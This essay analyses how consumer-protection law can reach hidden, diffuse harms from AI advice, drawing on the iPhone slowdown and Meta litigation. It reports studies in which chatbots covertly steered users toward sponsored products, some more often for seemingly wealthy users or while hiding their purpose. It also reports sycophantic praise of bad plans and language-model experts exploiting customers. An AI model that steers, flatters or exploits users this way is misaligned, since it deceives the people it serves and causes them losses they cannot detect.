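# Enforcing the law when people cannot tell that an AI system has harmed them

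## Harm that goes unnoticed, and who can act on it

Consumer protection law forbids businesses to mislead or cheat their customers. Enforcement relies heavily on customers who notice a problem and report it to the company, a regulator or a lawyer, who can then investigate. This works poorly for AI systems that give advice, because people who follow slanted or careless advice often don't know that anything went wrong. A hidden harm is one that most of its victims cannot detect or cannot trace to its cause. Anyone who takes legal action over a hidden harm will usually be acting for the victims without having heard from most of them. This is representative enforcement, meaning proceedings in court or before a complaints body that one party brings on behalf of many who have not acted themselves.

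Suppose a man asks a chatbot which electric kettle to buy. It recommends one for $48 and gives sensible reasons, so he buys it, and the kettle works. An equally good kettle cost $41, but the company that runs the chatbot earns a commission on the first one and has told the model to favour it. He has lost seven dollars and will never know. If a million people take the same advice, they lose seven million dollars in total, yet no single buyer has reason to spend even an afternoon on his share. This is a diffuse harm, meaning one spread over many people who each lose little. The slant in the answers is an example of steering, which means designing an AI system to push its answers toward an aim that nobody has told the user about.

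The kettle example is invented, but its commercial setting is real. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) recounts that Google extended advertising to its AI Overviews on desktop in May 2025 and that OpenAI began a pilot of ads in ChatGPT in January 2026. The software company Adobe expects AI-assisted traffic to US retail sites to rise 130% this holiday season over last year's, according to The News International's *Your AI shopping assistant may be quoting prices stores never posted* (2026). These developments could give companies a reason to slant their answers for money, though they don't show that any company does so.

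In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 23 models on a simulated flight-booking service. Each model could recommend a cheap flight or a sponsored one at nearly twice the price, and its instructions encouraged but did not require it to favour the sponsoring airlines. Eighteen of the models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83% of trials and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%. On average, the models recommended the sponsored flight more often to users who seemed well off (64%) than to users who seemed poor (49%). No real traveller lost money, and newer models have since replaced the ones tested.

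*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports a similar experiment on people. Each of the 2,012 participants chose an e-book from a real catalogue. The researchers had designated a random fifth of the titles as sponsored, and in most conditions they did not tell participants which ones. When an ordinary search page ranked the sponsored books higher, 22.4% of participants picked one, about what chance would give. When a chatbot was instructed to promote them, 61.2% picked one, and fewer than one in four of those participants said afterwards that they had noticed any bias. A chatbot that was also instructed to hide its purpose persuaded fewer people (40.7%), but only 14.6% noticed any bias.

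The 61% figure leaves it unclear whether these readers lost anything. When the researchers offered a dollar in place of the book, people the chatbot had persuaded kept the book about as often as everyone else, and learning the truth lowered the share who kept it by only about five percentage points. Evidence that an AI system steered people does not prove that they lost anything, and the loss is usually harder to prove than the steering.

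### Three ways a harm stays hidden

*The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes* (Felstiner, Abel and Sarat, 1980) describes three steps that must happen before anyone goes to law. A person must see an experience as an injury (naming), hold somebody else at fault (blaming), and ask that somebody for a remedy (claiming). Most potential disputes end early in this process. The paper gives the example of shipyard workers who took it for granted that ten years of installing insulation would leave them short of breath. Asbestosis became a basis for compensation only once the workers stopped seeing this as normal.

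The kettle buyer does not reach the naming stage because he does not know of the loss. Neither does a grocery shopper who cannot see that a neighbour pays less for the same items. Miller's *Coalitions of the Scammed* cites an investigation that found the delivery company Instacart charging individualised prices at several grocery chains, with differences that could amount to about $1,200 a year for a family of four.

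A person may also know of a loss but not its cause. Someone who moves her savings on a chatbot's suggestion and does badly can see the loss on her bank statement, but she will probably blame the market, and she cannot check how she would have done with better advice.

Or the person knows the cause and does not know that it was wrongful and systematic. Suppose a chatbot praises a hopeless business plan and the owner loses money on it. He remembers the praise perfectly well. He puts it down to a one-off mistake, or to his own foolishness, because he cannot see the same thing happening in thousands of other conversations. (Sycophancy is the usual word for a chatbot's tendency to agree with and flatter its user at the expense of accuracy.)

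These obstacles call for different help. The kettle buyer needs only a letter with a refund. The saver needs someone to compare large numbers of people who did and did not take the advice, and the business owner needs someone to collect other people's conversations. Felstiner and colleagues sketched how such a comparison can work even when individuals do not know they were harmed. If 30% of people exposed to a given dose of radiation will develop cancer, and only 10% of an exposed group know that they are sick, then another 20% must be sick without knowing it, although nobody can yet say who they are. This is aggregate proof, meaning evidence that a group was harmed, and how much, that does not show which members were harmed.

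A buyer can suffer a hidden loss even when nobody has done anything wrong. Guo, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition*, model an honest shopping assistant that shortlists the two best products for each buyer. The buyer then gives too much weight to either price or quality, whichever stands out. In some cases the buyer's best option stays on the list and even gets cheaper, but the buyer still ends up worse off than without the assistant, because they switch to a lower-quality product and the money saved does not make up for the lost quality. Someone suing on that buyer's behalf could point to a real loss, but nobody in the model is to blame for it.

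### Advice as a credence good

Economists sort goods by when the buyer can judge them. In *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011), everyone already knows what petrol is like, buyers can inspect clothes before paying, and they can judge wine once they drink it. Michael Darby and Edi Karni introduced the term "credence good" in 1973 for a good whose quality the buyer often cannot judge even afterwards. *Credence goods in the literature* (Balafoutas and Kerschbamer, 2020) includes the services of doctors, lawyers, car mechanics and financial advisers. Because only the seller knows what the customer needs, the seller can cheat in three ways. A mechanic facing a leaky cooler can replace only the gasket when the whole cooler needs replacing (undertreatment), replace the cooler when a new gasket would do (overtreatment), or replace the gasket and bill for a cooler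 (overcharging).

When a chatbot advises someone on which kettle, fund or treatment to choose, that person may not notice harm from bad advice, because they see only what followed from it and not what better advice would have brought. Wrong prices are easier to notice. In one vendor's test, which The News International reported, chatbots gave the right current price in 85% of 913 answers, with a median error of $300 in the rest. A shopper can catch that sort of mistake at the checkout.

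Human experts often exploit customers who cannot judge what they need. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer describe a study in which one patient who needed no dental work visited 180 Swiss dentists, and 50 of them recommended treatment. In another study, more than half of the repairs mechanics made during undercover visits were unnecessary. Insurance agents in India recommended a suitable product as rarely as 5% of the time. Researchers could measure this only because they already knew what the customer needed, which an ordinary customer does not know.

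A small calculation shows why competition does not cure the problem by itself. In the market that Erlei (2025), in *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, uses for experiments, a customer has a big or a small problem, each with probability one half, and gains 10 if an expert solves it. The expensive treatment costs the expert 6 and solves both problems; the cheap one costs 2 and solves only the small one. Suppose customers cannot check the treatment and experts bear no liability for failure. A purely selfish expert then always gives the cheap treatment and charges the price p of the expensive one, and the customer can expect

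$$\tfrac{1}{2}(10-p)-\tfrac{1}{2}p = 5-p.$$

Staying away is worth 1.6 to the customer, so nobody pays more than 3.4. Prices are whole numbers, and competition between experts drives them down to 3, the lowest price that still leaves a profit. The customer then gets 2 on average and the expert gets 1. Honest treatment would have given them 6 in total (a gain of 10 minus an average cost of 4), so half the value is lost. Customers can see the price but not the treatment, so competition lowers the price without improving the treatment.

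Real people do better than the theory predicts, because many experts are more honest than it assumes. When Erlei had language models act as the experts for human customers, the market was generally less efficient than with human experts, and the models earned more at the customers' expense. In another version, human experts could delegate their decisions to a model and choose its objective. This produced large gains when customers could see the objective, but the gains disappeared when it was hidden. These were one-shot games with no reputation to protect, so they probably overstate how badly a company with repeat customers would behave.

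### Enforcement that waits for victims

In *Incognito Consumer Harm*, Yunsieg Kim (2026) describes wrongdoing that a business designs so that most victims will not notice it. Examples include a robot vacuum cleaner that secretly records video at home, a browser extension that logs everything its user does online, and a dating app that keeps the photo IDs it promised to delete. Victims who notice nothing do not complain to regulators or hire lawyers. Public and private enforcement in the United States both rely on victims to come forward first, so discovery depends more on leaks, hacks, whistleblowers and other accidents than on routine enforcement.

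Figures on ordinary fraud suggest that complaints are a weak signal of harm even when victims have something to notice. Anderson's *To Whom Do Victims of Mass-Market Consumer Fraud Complain?* (2021) used three surveys sponsored by the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and found that about 45% of fraud victims complained to someone outside their family and friends, mostly to the seller. Only 4.8% went to a government body or a Better Business Bureau (a private organisation that takes complaints about businesses), and fewer than 1% to a state or federal authority. Among people billed for something they never agreed to buy, 61% complained to somebody, compared with fewer than 20% of those who bought a fraudulent computer repair, a textbook credence good. Raval's *What Determines Consumer Complaining Behavior* compared victims with complainants in four law-enforcement cases and found several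 orders of magnitude fewer complaints than victims. Places with more victims did produce more complaints, so complaints still give some indication of where fraud occurs.

Kim's sharper point is that scholars who describe invisible harms often propose procedural reforms, bans or enhanced damages, all of which depend on somebody having already found the harm. As a rough illustration for damages, if steering earns a company $10 million and the chance of discovery is one in a hundred, an order to pay back the gain costs the company $100,000 in expectation. Tripling the damages raises that to $300,000, so steering is still profitable. Kim argues that reform should start with detection, and adds that even after a concealed risk or a loss of control comes to light, courts often fail to treat it as the concrete injury a person must have suffered to have standing to sue.

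Lu (2025), in *Regulating Algorithmic Harms*, largely agrees about how such harms are discovered. Millions of people knew little about how Meta's algorithms used their data until whistleblowers spoke. Lu relies partly on disclosure duties to make such harms visible, but the e-book experiment gives some reason to doubt that disclosure is effective. When Salvi and colleagues warned participants and labeled the promoted books "Sponsored", 55.5% still chose one, a drop too small to be statistically significant.

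Kim's category is narrower than hidden harm. A company may never have meant its chatbot to flatter people into bad decisions, and may not know how often it does. Investigators then have no deliberate concealment to get past, but there may also be no incriminating memo to leak and no insider who knows enough to blow the whistle.

### How much comes to light anyway

However, a number of outsiders now test chatbots and publish what they find. Landymore (2026), in *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop*, reported on a test by the company Podqi with questions about some 151 brands. Perplexity showed risky shopping sites in 15% of its answers, ChatGPT in 8% and Gemini in 4%. Such results give the worst performer a reason to improve and shoppers a reason to switch. Shoppers also reject about six in ten of the products that AI assistants suggest, according to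 research that Broderick (2026) described in *AI is changing how consumers shop, but bad recommendations could cost brands*. *Just Ask for a Table*, which repeated the sponsored-flight experiment and got much the same result, found that users can avoid most of the steering with a short prompt. The strongest prompt cut sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 across ten open-source models, and to zero in two OpenAI models.

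Some legislators also hope that markets will help. *Consumer Agents* (2026) describes laws that require dominant companies to share data with independent digital helpers, and others that enlist very large firms to protect consumers from other businesses. A helper that works for the buyer could, in principle, check the kettle recommendation before he pays.

This is a serious argument, but it works best for faults that anyone can check from outside, such as a fake shop, which is fake for every user. Steering that varies with the user's apparent income is much harder to spot from a tester's account. Wu and colleagues could measure it because they wrote the sponsor's instructions themselves. Salvi and colleagues point out that auditing such systems is hard without access to their objectives, constraints and logs. A user who suspects nothing also has no particular reason to type the protective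 prompt.

Research on corporate fraud comes closest to measuring what hidden wrongdoing comes to light and who exposes it. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (US National Bureau of Economic Research, 2007) summarises a study for the bureau of 230 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. The Securities and Exchange Commission, the authority charged with finding such frauds, identified fewer than 6% of them. Including auditors and industry regulators raised the official watchdogs' share to only just over 35%. Employees, journalists and others found the rest, mostly by coming across the fraud in their normal work, and no single type of detector accounted for more than a fifth.

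That supports the optimists on who finds things out, but it doesn't cover what nobody found. In later work, Dyck and coauthors compared companies that came under unusual scrutiny after losing their auditor, Arthur Andersen, with other companies. They put the chance that a corporate fraud comes to light in normal times at about one third (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 0.45), and regard that as an upper bound. The chance is probably lower than a third for hidden consumer harm, because large companies are watched closely by investors with millions at stake, and nobody has that much at stake in kettle recommendations.

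Another objection is that some of the harm may not exist. PYMNTS's *Taking the Con Out of Consumer Protection* (2026) argues that claims of consumer injury should meet standards of evidence similar to those that online firms must meet, with a testable link between a failure to disclose and consumers' later decisions. This standard seems fair, but it is hardest to meet for those acting on behalf of people who cannot testify to their own loss.

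### Four representatives

A state attorney general is the chief legal officer of a US state and is elected in most states. The office can open an investigation without a complaint and can usually demand documents before it files a case. It can sue under the state's unfair and deceptive practices law, which lets a public enforcer act against misleading or unfair business conduct. It can also sue as parens patriae, using the state's power to sue for the well-being of its residents as a whole. The attorney general controls the case and may settle it without asking the residents. Penalties go to the state, and residents receive money only if the judgment or settlement sets some aside for them.

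A consumer-protection agency does comparable work, often for a whole country. Examples include the FTC in the United States and the Competition and Markets Authority in Britain. The agency chooses its own cases, and its leadership decides whether to sue, settle or drop them. Fines go to the government, and customers get refunds where the statute allows them. Some regulators can also order a redress scheme, under which firms must find and compensate the customers they harmed. This is useful for hidden harm because customers don't need to have noticed the harm to be compensated.

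A class action is a private lawsuit in which a few named people sue for everyone in the same position. In practice, a law firm often starts the suit, finds the named plaintiffs, pays the costs in advance and runs the case. A judge must first grant class certification, a decision that the claims are similar enough to try together, and must approve any settlement. After the lawyers take their fee, the money goes to the members of the class, often only to those who send in a form. Miller also values these suits because they can show people that they are part of a widely scattered pattern of harm. Europe has a similar procedure, the representative action, in which an officially approved organisation, typically a consumer association, sues on behalf of consumers. The organisation controls the case, and any compensation goes to the consumers, in some countries only to those who have signed up.

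An ombudsman is an independent office that investigates complaints without a court case, normally at no charge to the complainant, and recommends or orders a remedy. Some ombudsmen can open an investigation on their own initiative, but an individual normally has to complain first, which seems poorly suited to harm that individuals cannot see. Still, one persistent complainant may expose a practice that affected thousands. Any payment goes to the person who complained, and others in the same position depend on the company or public body to extend the remedy to them.

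Four questions help in comparing what these representatives achieve. The first is who discovered the harm, which may have been a victim, an insider, a journalist or the enforcer's own staff. The second is what the representative had to prove. A public enforcer can sometimes win by showing that a practice was likely to mislead, while a private claim for damages generally requires an actual loss. The third is what evidence proved the case, since internal documents, product tests and statistics on users can each be used to prove different things. The fourth is what the people harmed received. A state may collect a large penalty over the kettles without the buyer getting back his seven dollars or being told that he lost them.

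## Slowed iPhones and degraded chatbot answers

In January 2017 Apple released a software update that slowed some older iPhones, and did not tell their owners. Owners could notice the slowdown, but people expect phones to slow with age, so few had reason to suspect the update. The case is a useful comparison for chatbots because Apple changed the quality of a product people were already using. Four representatives took up the case, and three have finished.

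Apple was dealing with a real fault. An ageing battery can supply less power at any one moment, and a phone shuts down when it needs more than its battery can supply. The update, iOS 10.2.1, included a feature that estimated the risk of a shutdown from the battery's condition, its charge and the temperature. When the risk was high, the feature took measures such as capping the processor's speed or dimming the screen. The release notes mentioned only bug fixes and security, according to *Justin Gutmann v Apple Inc* (2026), the Competition Appeal Tribunal's judgment in the British case. In February Apple added a line about better power management to avoid unexpected shutdowns, but it still did not mention slower phones.

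### How the slowdown came to light

The evidence came from Geekbench, an app that scores how fast a phone runs. The founder of the company that makes it later explained the discovery to Canadian members of parliament. Geekbench users complained of slow iPhones in September 2017, but the company saw no obvious cause and could not reproduce the problem (Poole, 2018, *iPhone Performances and their Batteries*). In December, a Reddit user called TeckFire reported that an iPhone 6S had sped up again after a battery replacement (WHYY, *Apple says it slows older iPhones to save their battery life*).

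Poole then plotted about 120,000 scores that owners of the iPhone 6s and iPhone 7 had uploaded, with a separate curve for each version of the operating system. Under iOS 10.2.0, the scores had a single peak around the average. Under iOS 10.2.1, that peak remained, and four smaller ones appeared at lower scores. The new peaks suggested that software was holding some phones at preset speeds, because worn batteries alone should have produced a continuous spread of low scores under both versions.

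A single owner could not have seen this. She has one phone and one score, which can tell her that her phone is slow but not whether phones like hers were slow before the update. She could not go back to the old software to check, either, because Apple's update was irreversible, as JURIST's *France fines Apple €25 million for slowing old iPhones without warning* (2020) notes. TeckFire got further than most, since swapping the battery is a proper experiment. But the result fits an innocent story too, in which old batteries just make phones slow. It took the pooled scores to connect the slowdown to the update, and Primate Labs, the company behind Geekbench, had them only because users were uploading at least 400,000 results a month for their own reasons. (People who run speed tests on their phones are not typical owners, so the plots cannot show what share of all iPhones Apple had slowed.)

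MacRumors' *Geekbench Results Visualize Possible Link Between iPhone Slowdowns and Degraded Batteries* (2017) reported on the plots on 18 December. Two days later, Apple confirmed that it had slowed iPhones with degraded batteries.

Much of the practical remedy followed from the publicity. Apple apologised and cut the price of a replacement battery from $79 to $29, according to Claims Journal (2020). In March 2018 it released iOS 11.3, which left the feature off until a phone shut down unexpectedly, then notified the owner and let them turn it off. Owners who had read the news could therefore restore their phone's speed for $29, or for nothing if they accepted the risk of shutdowns. No court or regulator had ordered any of this. The legal proceedings were mostly about payments for past conduct and what Apple had to tell people in future.

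### What owners received

American consumers filed 67 federal class actions, which a judicial panel merged into one. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit's *In re Apple Inc. Device Performance Litigation* (2022) describes a complaint with 122 named plaintiffs and 76 claims. The trial judge dismissed the claims that the batteries were defective. He let the plaintiffs proceed on a theory of computer intrusion, under computer-fraud statutes and trespass to chattels, an old rule against interfering with other people's movable property. Under this theory, the wrong was altering other people's phones, so the plaintiffs did not have to show that Apple had sold them a bad product.

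Apple settled in 2020 without admitting wrongdoing, so the plaintiffs never had to prove their case at trial. It agreed to pay $25 for each phone with an approved claim, and between $310 million and $500 million in total. The administrator sent more than 90 million emails and about 5.6 million postcards, and received 3,284,985 claims. Class counsel, the law firm Cotchett, Pitre & McCarthy (2024), put the class at about 100 million people, so roughly 3% filed claims. By January 2021 the administrator had approved 2.27 million claims. Most rejected claims did not match an eligible phone.

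So few people claimed that the payment rose to $92.17 per phone, twice the $46 that the plaintiffs' expert had considered the maximum loss. The firm says it recovered more than 100% of the claimed damages, which is true for those who were paid. If 100 million people had each claimed for one phone, each would have received $5 under the $500 million cap, before legal fees. The first fee award was $80.6 million. Appeals delayed the payments until January 2024, seven years after the update.

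To collect, owners had to swear that they had "experienced diminished performance" before 21 December 2017. Some class members objected that the deal extinguished every owner's claim but paid only those who could swear to this. The appeals court found the compromise reasonable, because the update had not slowed every phone equally and some owners had suffered no loss. That reasoning is fair, but the requirement also excluded owners who had never noticed that their phones were slow. Someone who had noticed and blamed the phone's age could still claim once the email explained the real cause. Owners whose email went to a spam folder also got nothing, a problem that the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2023) acknowledged when it approved the settlement a second time. The appeals court had sent the case back because the judge had presumed the deal to be fair when he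 should have examined it more sceptically.

The state attorneys general began a joint investigation under their consumer protection laws in February 2018. California's complaint alleged that Apple had promised better power management instead of admitting that the updates would reduce performance, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Becerra Announces $113 Million Multistate Settlement Against Apple* (2020). The states also alleged that Apple had profited by selling new phones to people whose old ones it had slowed. Apple paid $113 million, of which California received $24.6 million. The money covers legal fees and future consumer protection work, as WABE's *Apple Agrees To Pay $113 Million To Settle ‘Batterygate’ Case* reported. Owners could not claim any of it, and the Tennessee Attorney General referred them to the class settlement in *AG Slatery Announces $113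 Million Settlement with Apple over iPhone Throttling* (2020).

The states did obtain rules for Apple's future conduct. The company must clearly notify affected customers when an update materially changes their phone's performance, and must show the battery's condition in the phone's settings. The harm had stayed hidden because nobody mentioned it, so these rules may be worth more than a small cheque, though they do nothing for people who had already replaced their phones.

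In France, the campaign group Halt Planned Obsolescence complained to the authorities, and the consumer authority, the DGCCRF, opened an inquiry in January 2018. The DGCCRF treated Apple's silence as a misleading commercial practice by omission. DW's *Apple fined €25 million for slowing iPhone software* (2020) reported that Apple agreed in February 2020 to pay the fine. Because it was a fine, there was no claims process for owners. It came before the American settlements took effect, probably in part because the authority had to establish what Apple had left out but not how much each owner had lost.

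The British claim is much larger and slower. Justin Gutmann, a consumer campaigner, is suing on behalf of everyone in the affected group who does not opt out. He originally sought up to £1.6 billion, with a midpoint of £853 million, according to Insurance Journal's *Mass London Lawsuit Against Apple Over iPhone Batteries Can Proceed, Tribunal Rules* (2023). He argues that Apple abused a dominant market position, and that if it had been open about slowing the phones, unhappy owners would have pressed it for redress and got some. He no longer argues that the phones were substandard, and he accepts that Apple did not slow them to make people upgrade.

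This requires evidence of what would have happened if Apple had disclosed the feature from the start. Apple replies that it paid no compensation even when it did disclose the feature. It also says that it kept quiet at first because it wanted feedback from users who hadn't been told what to look for, and that complaints rose once it published an explanation. That rise is hard to interpret, because some people had presumably just learned the cause of a real problem, while others may have started noticing a slowness that had never bothered them.

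In March 2026 the Competition Appeal Tribunal allowed the core of the claim to continue. It reasoned that manufacturers need not explain every engineering compromise in a new phone, but that Apple had altered phones people already owned without giving them an informed choice. The tribunal struck out the claims about phones sold with the feature already installed and about the optional version that came with iOS 11.3. It has provisionally scheduled a first trial for the summer term of 2028, more than eleven years after the update, and no British owner has received anything from the case so far.

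### When a chatbot gets worse

Chatbot users often suspect that a model has become worse, and sometimes they are right. In September 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published *A postmortem of three recent issues*, about bugs that had degraded some of Claude's answers in August and early September. One bug sent some requests to servers set up for much longer documents. It began on 5 August and at first affected 0.8% of requests to the model Claude Sonnet 4. A routine change on 29 August increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, the company's programming tool, during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server.

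Users started complaining in early August, but Anthropic could not at first distinguish their reports from the usual variation in feedback. Its own tests missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read, and the three bugs produced different symptoms on different systems, so the complaints did not point to a single cause. By late August there were enough persistent complaints for the company to investigate. The complaints were useful, as they were for Geekbench, but someone with better data had to explain them.

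Apple chose to slow the phones and chose what to say about it, whereas these bugs were accidents. Anthropic said that the bugs alone were to blame and that it never reduces quality because of demand or server load. Users cannot check this. To them, a bug that sends requests to the wrong server could look just like a company quietly saving money by giving paying customers a cheaper model.

The law would probably treat deliberate and accidental degradation quite differently. If a provider sells access to its best model but secretly answers with a weaker one at busy times, an attorney general could argue that this is deceptive in much the same way as Apple's release notes, and customers could argue that they did not get what they paid for. If the degradation is accidental, there may be no misleading statement until the company discovers the fault. The case would then depend on how soon the company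 told people and whether it had promised a certain quality.

The computer-intrusion theory that survived in the American case would be hard to apply to a chatbot, because it depended on Apple altering the owner's phone, and a chatbot usually runs on the provider's own machines. The British tribunal distinguished between designing a new phone and changing one already in use. That distinction would also be hard to apply, because a subscriber owns no copy of the model.

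Evidence is harder to come by as well. An owner can keep a slow iPhone in a drawer, test it again years later and put in a new battery to see what happens. A chatbot can answer the same question well once and badly the next time with nothing wrong at all. Suppose a model normally succeeds at some task 80% of the time, and 70% of the time when degraded. A user who starts out thinking the two equally likely, and then sees one failure, should put the chance of degradation at only

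$$\frac{0.3}{0.3+0.2}=60\%.$$

Many repeated tests would show whether a chatbot's answers had got worse, but only if someone ran them while the fault was present. Providers replace models and change the software around them, and after a fix, outsiders may be unable to test the faulty version. Poole could look back at scores from before the update because users had already uploaded them. A similar comparison for chatbots would need dated results collected before anyone suspected a problem.

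A chatbot company, however, may hold better records than Apple did. Apple knew which phones had downloaded the update but apparently not whether or when their owners had installed it, which is one reason the settlement relied on sworn statements. If a chatbot company's logs show which requests went to a faulty server or a weaker model, it could credit the affected accounts without users having to notice the problem or fill in a form. A representative would first have to get those logs, or persuade a court or regulator to make the company use them.

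## The states' case against Meta

In August 2026 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, agreed to pay 47 American states up to $17.1 billion, about 150 times what Apple had paid the states over slow iPhones. The states accused Meta of designing both platforms so that teenagers would use them compulsively, and of misleading the public about the danger. Machine-learning models rank the posts in both feeds. A teenager may well notice that she spends too long on Instagram and sleeps badly, but she cannot tell how much of this comes from the app's design. She also has not seen what Meta's researchers learned about users like her.

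### How a state sues for its residents

Parens patriae is Latin for "parent of the country". In England it described the king's role as guardian of people who could not look after themselves, mainly children and people with mental illness. American states inherited the role, and from about 1900 the US Supreme Court let them use the same idea to sue on behalf of their residents as a whole. Several early cases were about pollution, including Missouri's suit over Chicago's sewage in the Mississippi and Georgia's over fumes from copper smelters just across the Tennessee border.

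The modern test comes from *Alfred L. Snapp & Son v. Puerto Rico*, a 1982 Supreme Court case. Puerto Rico claimed that Virginia apple growers had broken federal law by turning away Puerto Rican workers in favour of foreign ones. A trial judge dismissed the case, partly because it involved only 787 temporary jobs in a population of about three million, but the Supreme Court let it proceed. A state needs a "quasi-sovereign interest", meaning a stake of its own beyond the interests of the particular people harmed. One such interest is the health and well-being, both physical and economic, of its residents in general. Another is ensuring that they are not shut out of the benefits of the federal system. The Court set no minimum share of the population that must be affected, and it counted indirect effects as well as direct ones. It also suggested asking whether the state would try to address the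 injury by passing a law if it could.

A state suing over slanted kettle recommendations would probably pass this test, because a million small losses add up to an economic harm to residents in general. Passing the test only lets the state bring the case, though. It must still show that the company broke a law, and to get compensation for residents it must normally prove what they lost.

Most modern consumer cases are instead brought under a state's unfair and deceptive practices law, which normally names the attorney general as an enforcer. The state sues to enforce its own statute, much as a prosecutor does, and need not show a quasi-sovereign interest. It can ask for an order to stop the conduct and for civil penalties, which are fines paid to the state. People often use "parens patriae" loosely for both kinds of suit, but the difference affects what residents get. Damages require proof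 of residents' losses, while a penalty depends on what the company did.

Congress has made the losses easier to prove in one field, antitrust. In 1973 a federal appeals court refused to let California recover what snack-food makers had allegedly overcharged its residents by fixing prices. Congress reversed that result in 1976. Under section 15c of title 15 of the US Code, an attorney general can sue for residents injured by a breach of the Sherman Act, the main federal antitrust statute, and recover three times their losses, though residents can opt out. Under section 15d, once a court finds that a company fixed prices, the state can prove the total damage by statistics, sampling or a calculation of the overcharge, without proving any individual's claim.

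Suppose bakers conspire to add ten cents to the price of a loaf, and a state's residents buy 40 million loaves. The damage is $4 million, which the court triples to $12 million. No shopper needs to have kept a receipt or noticed the overcharge. The court then decides how to distribute the money, and must give each person a reasonable opportunity to claim a share.

This procedure is close to ideal for a hidden, diffuse harm, but it covers only the Sherman Act, and the statistical shortcut covers only price-fixing. A company that secretly steers its own chatbot's users has deceived them without conspiring with a competitor. Congress was responding to court decisions about antitrust, and price-fixing also suits statistical estimates unusually well, because buyers pay roughly the same overcharge on every loaf. Bad advice harms some people a great deal and others not at all, which makes the statistics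 harder, but that doesn't seem a good reason to rule them out. Private class actions in antitrust cases rely on similar statistics. Even within antitrust, the provisions help fewer shoppers than it seems, because in 1977 the Supreme Court largely limited federal damages to those who buy directly from the conspirators, and most people buy their bread from a shop.

### From a leak to a lawsuit

The case against Meta began in 2021, when Frances Haugen, a former employee, leaked internal research to the Wall Street Journal. The newspaper reported that the company knew Instagram could harm teenagers' mental health and body image, especially those of girls. Eight attorneys general from both parties then led an investigation (Ortutay, 2026, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*). In October 2023 a large group of states sued Meta together in federal court in California,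 and 29 of them took the case forward. Nine other attorneys general sued in their own states.

The 29 states used both routes described above, suing under their own consumer laws and under the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), a federal law that requires online services to notify parents and get their consent before collecting personal data from children under 13. COPPA lets attorneys general sue as parens patriae if they have "reason to believe" that a practice threatens residents' interests.

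In June 2026, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers denied Meta's request for summary judgment, which would have ended the case without a trial. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives her reasons. At this stage a judge must read the evidence in the light most favourable to the side opposing the motion, so her ruling shows what was enough to get to trial but does not establish that Meta broke the law. She ruled for the states on one point, finding that Meta had not followed COPPA's rules on notice and consent, but left the question of whether those rules applied to Meta at all for trial.

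### What the states had to show

The states cited more than a hundred statements that they considered deceptive, and needed only one strong enough for trial. The ruling focuses on a few. Meta told the BBC in 2018 that wanting something to be addictive never played a part in its design process. In 2021 Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, told Congress that he did not believe the research suggested the products were addictive. Antigone Davis, Meta's head of safety, also told Congress that year that she disagreed with calling them addictive.

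Meta replied that these statements could not be false, because the standard manuals of mental disorders do not list social media addiction. The judge thought an ordinary listener could take them to mean that Meta did not design its platforms to make teenagers use them compulsively to their own detriment, which a jury could find untrue. Meta also argued that the states needed consumer surveys to show how people understood its words. The judge disagreed, because if the platforms were designed to be addictive, the denials were misleading on their face.

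The states did not have to produce a user who had read one of these statements, believed it and been harmed. Under many of the state laws, the test is whether a statement is likely to mislead consumers. Some also require the statement to be material, meaning that it matters to people's decision to use the product. On materiality, the states' expert, Alter, argued that the platforms are so technical that consumers are particularly likely to rely on what the company tells them about health and safety. Economists reason in much the same way about credence goods. The argument would apply at least as strongly to a chatbot, whose users know even less about how it works.

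Meta objected that many of the statements never reached consumers, since executives had made some of them to investors or to Congress. The judge answered that Meta knew that the press reports widely on its earnings calls, and that the states had evidence that Meta later publicized its testimony. Meta could still make the argument at trial.

Meta counted 13 of the states' laws as requiring some form of knowledge by the company. It said that what some employees believed did not prove what its executives knew. The states had 2019 emails to Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, with research on problematic use. They also had his sworn testimony. A lawyer asked him whether Meta knew that problematic use was a real issue for a meaningful portion of its users, and he said yes.

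Several internal studies were also part of the evidence. A 2019 study described addiction as common on Instagram and most likely among older teenage girls. A 2023 presentation reported that 56% of the teenage Instagram users surveyed found it difficult to manage their time on social media, and that those who said it interfered with their lives were 2.1 times as likely to delete the app. A third study described teenagers as having "an addicts' narrative" about their use. Surveys like these are mainly useful as evidence of what Meta knew when its executives spoke. They cannot show that Instagram caused the problem, because unhappy teenagers may simply spend more time on their phones.

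The states' unfairness claims concerned the design of the platforms. The judge had earlier limited these claims to three features because of Section 230, a federal law that protects online services from liability for what their users post. The features were filters that alter a person's appearance, tools for restricting time on the platform, and the option of holding several Instagram accounts. The claims therefore did not cover the machine-learned ranking of posts, which is the part of the platforms most like a chatbot that steers its users. Section 230 may protect chatbot companies less, because a chatbot generates its own answers, but that is a separate legal dispute.

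To show unfairness, the states did need evidence of harm, though to teenagers as a group. The clinical psychologist Mitch Prinstein concluded that Meta's features encouraged problematic use and interfered with important daily activities. Internal documents also suggested that Meta had offered some of its time-limiting tools largely for public relations and that they did little to reduce use. Meta argued that the states had not separated the effect of the three features from the effect of social media in general. That seems a serious objection, because it would be hard to run an experiment that gave half the country Instagram without filters. The judge, relying on her earlier rulings, let the case proceed despite the objection.

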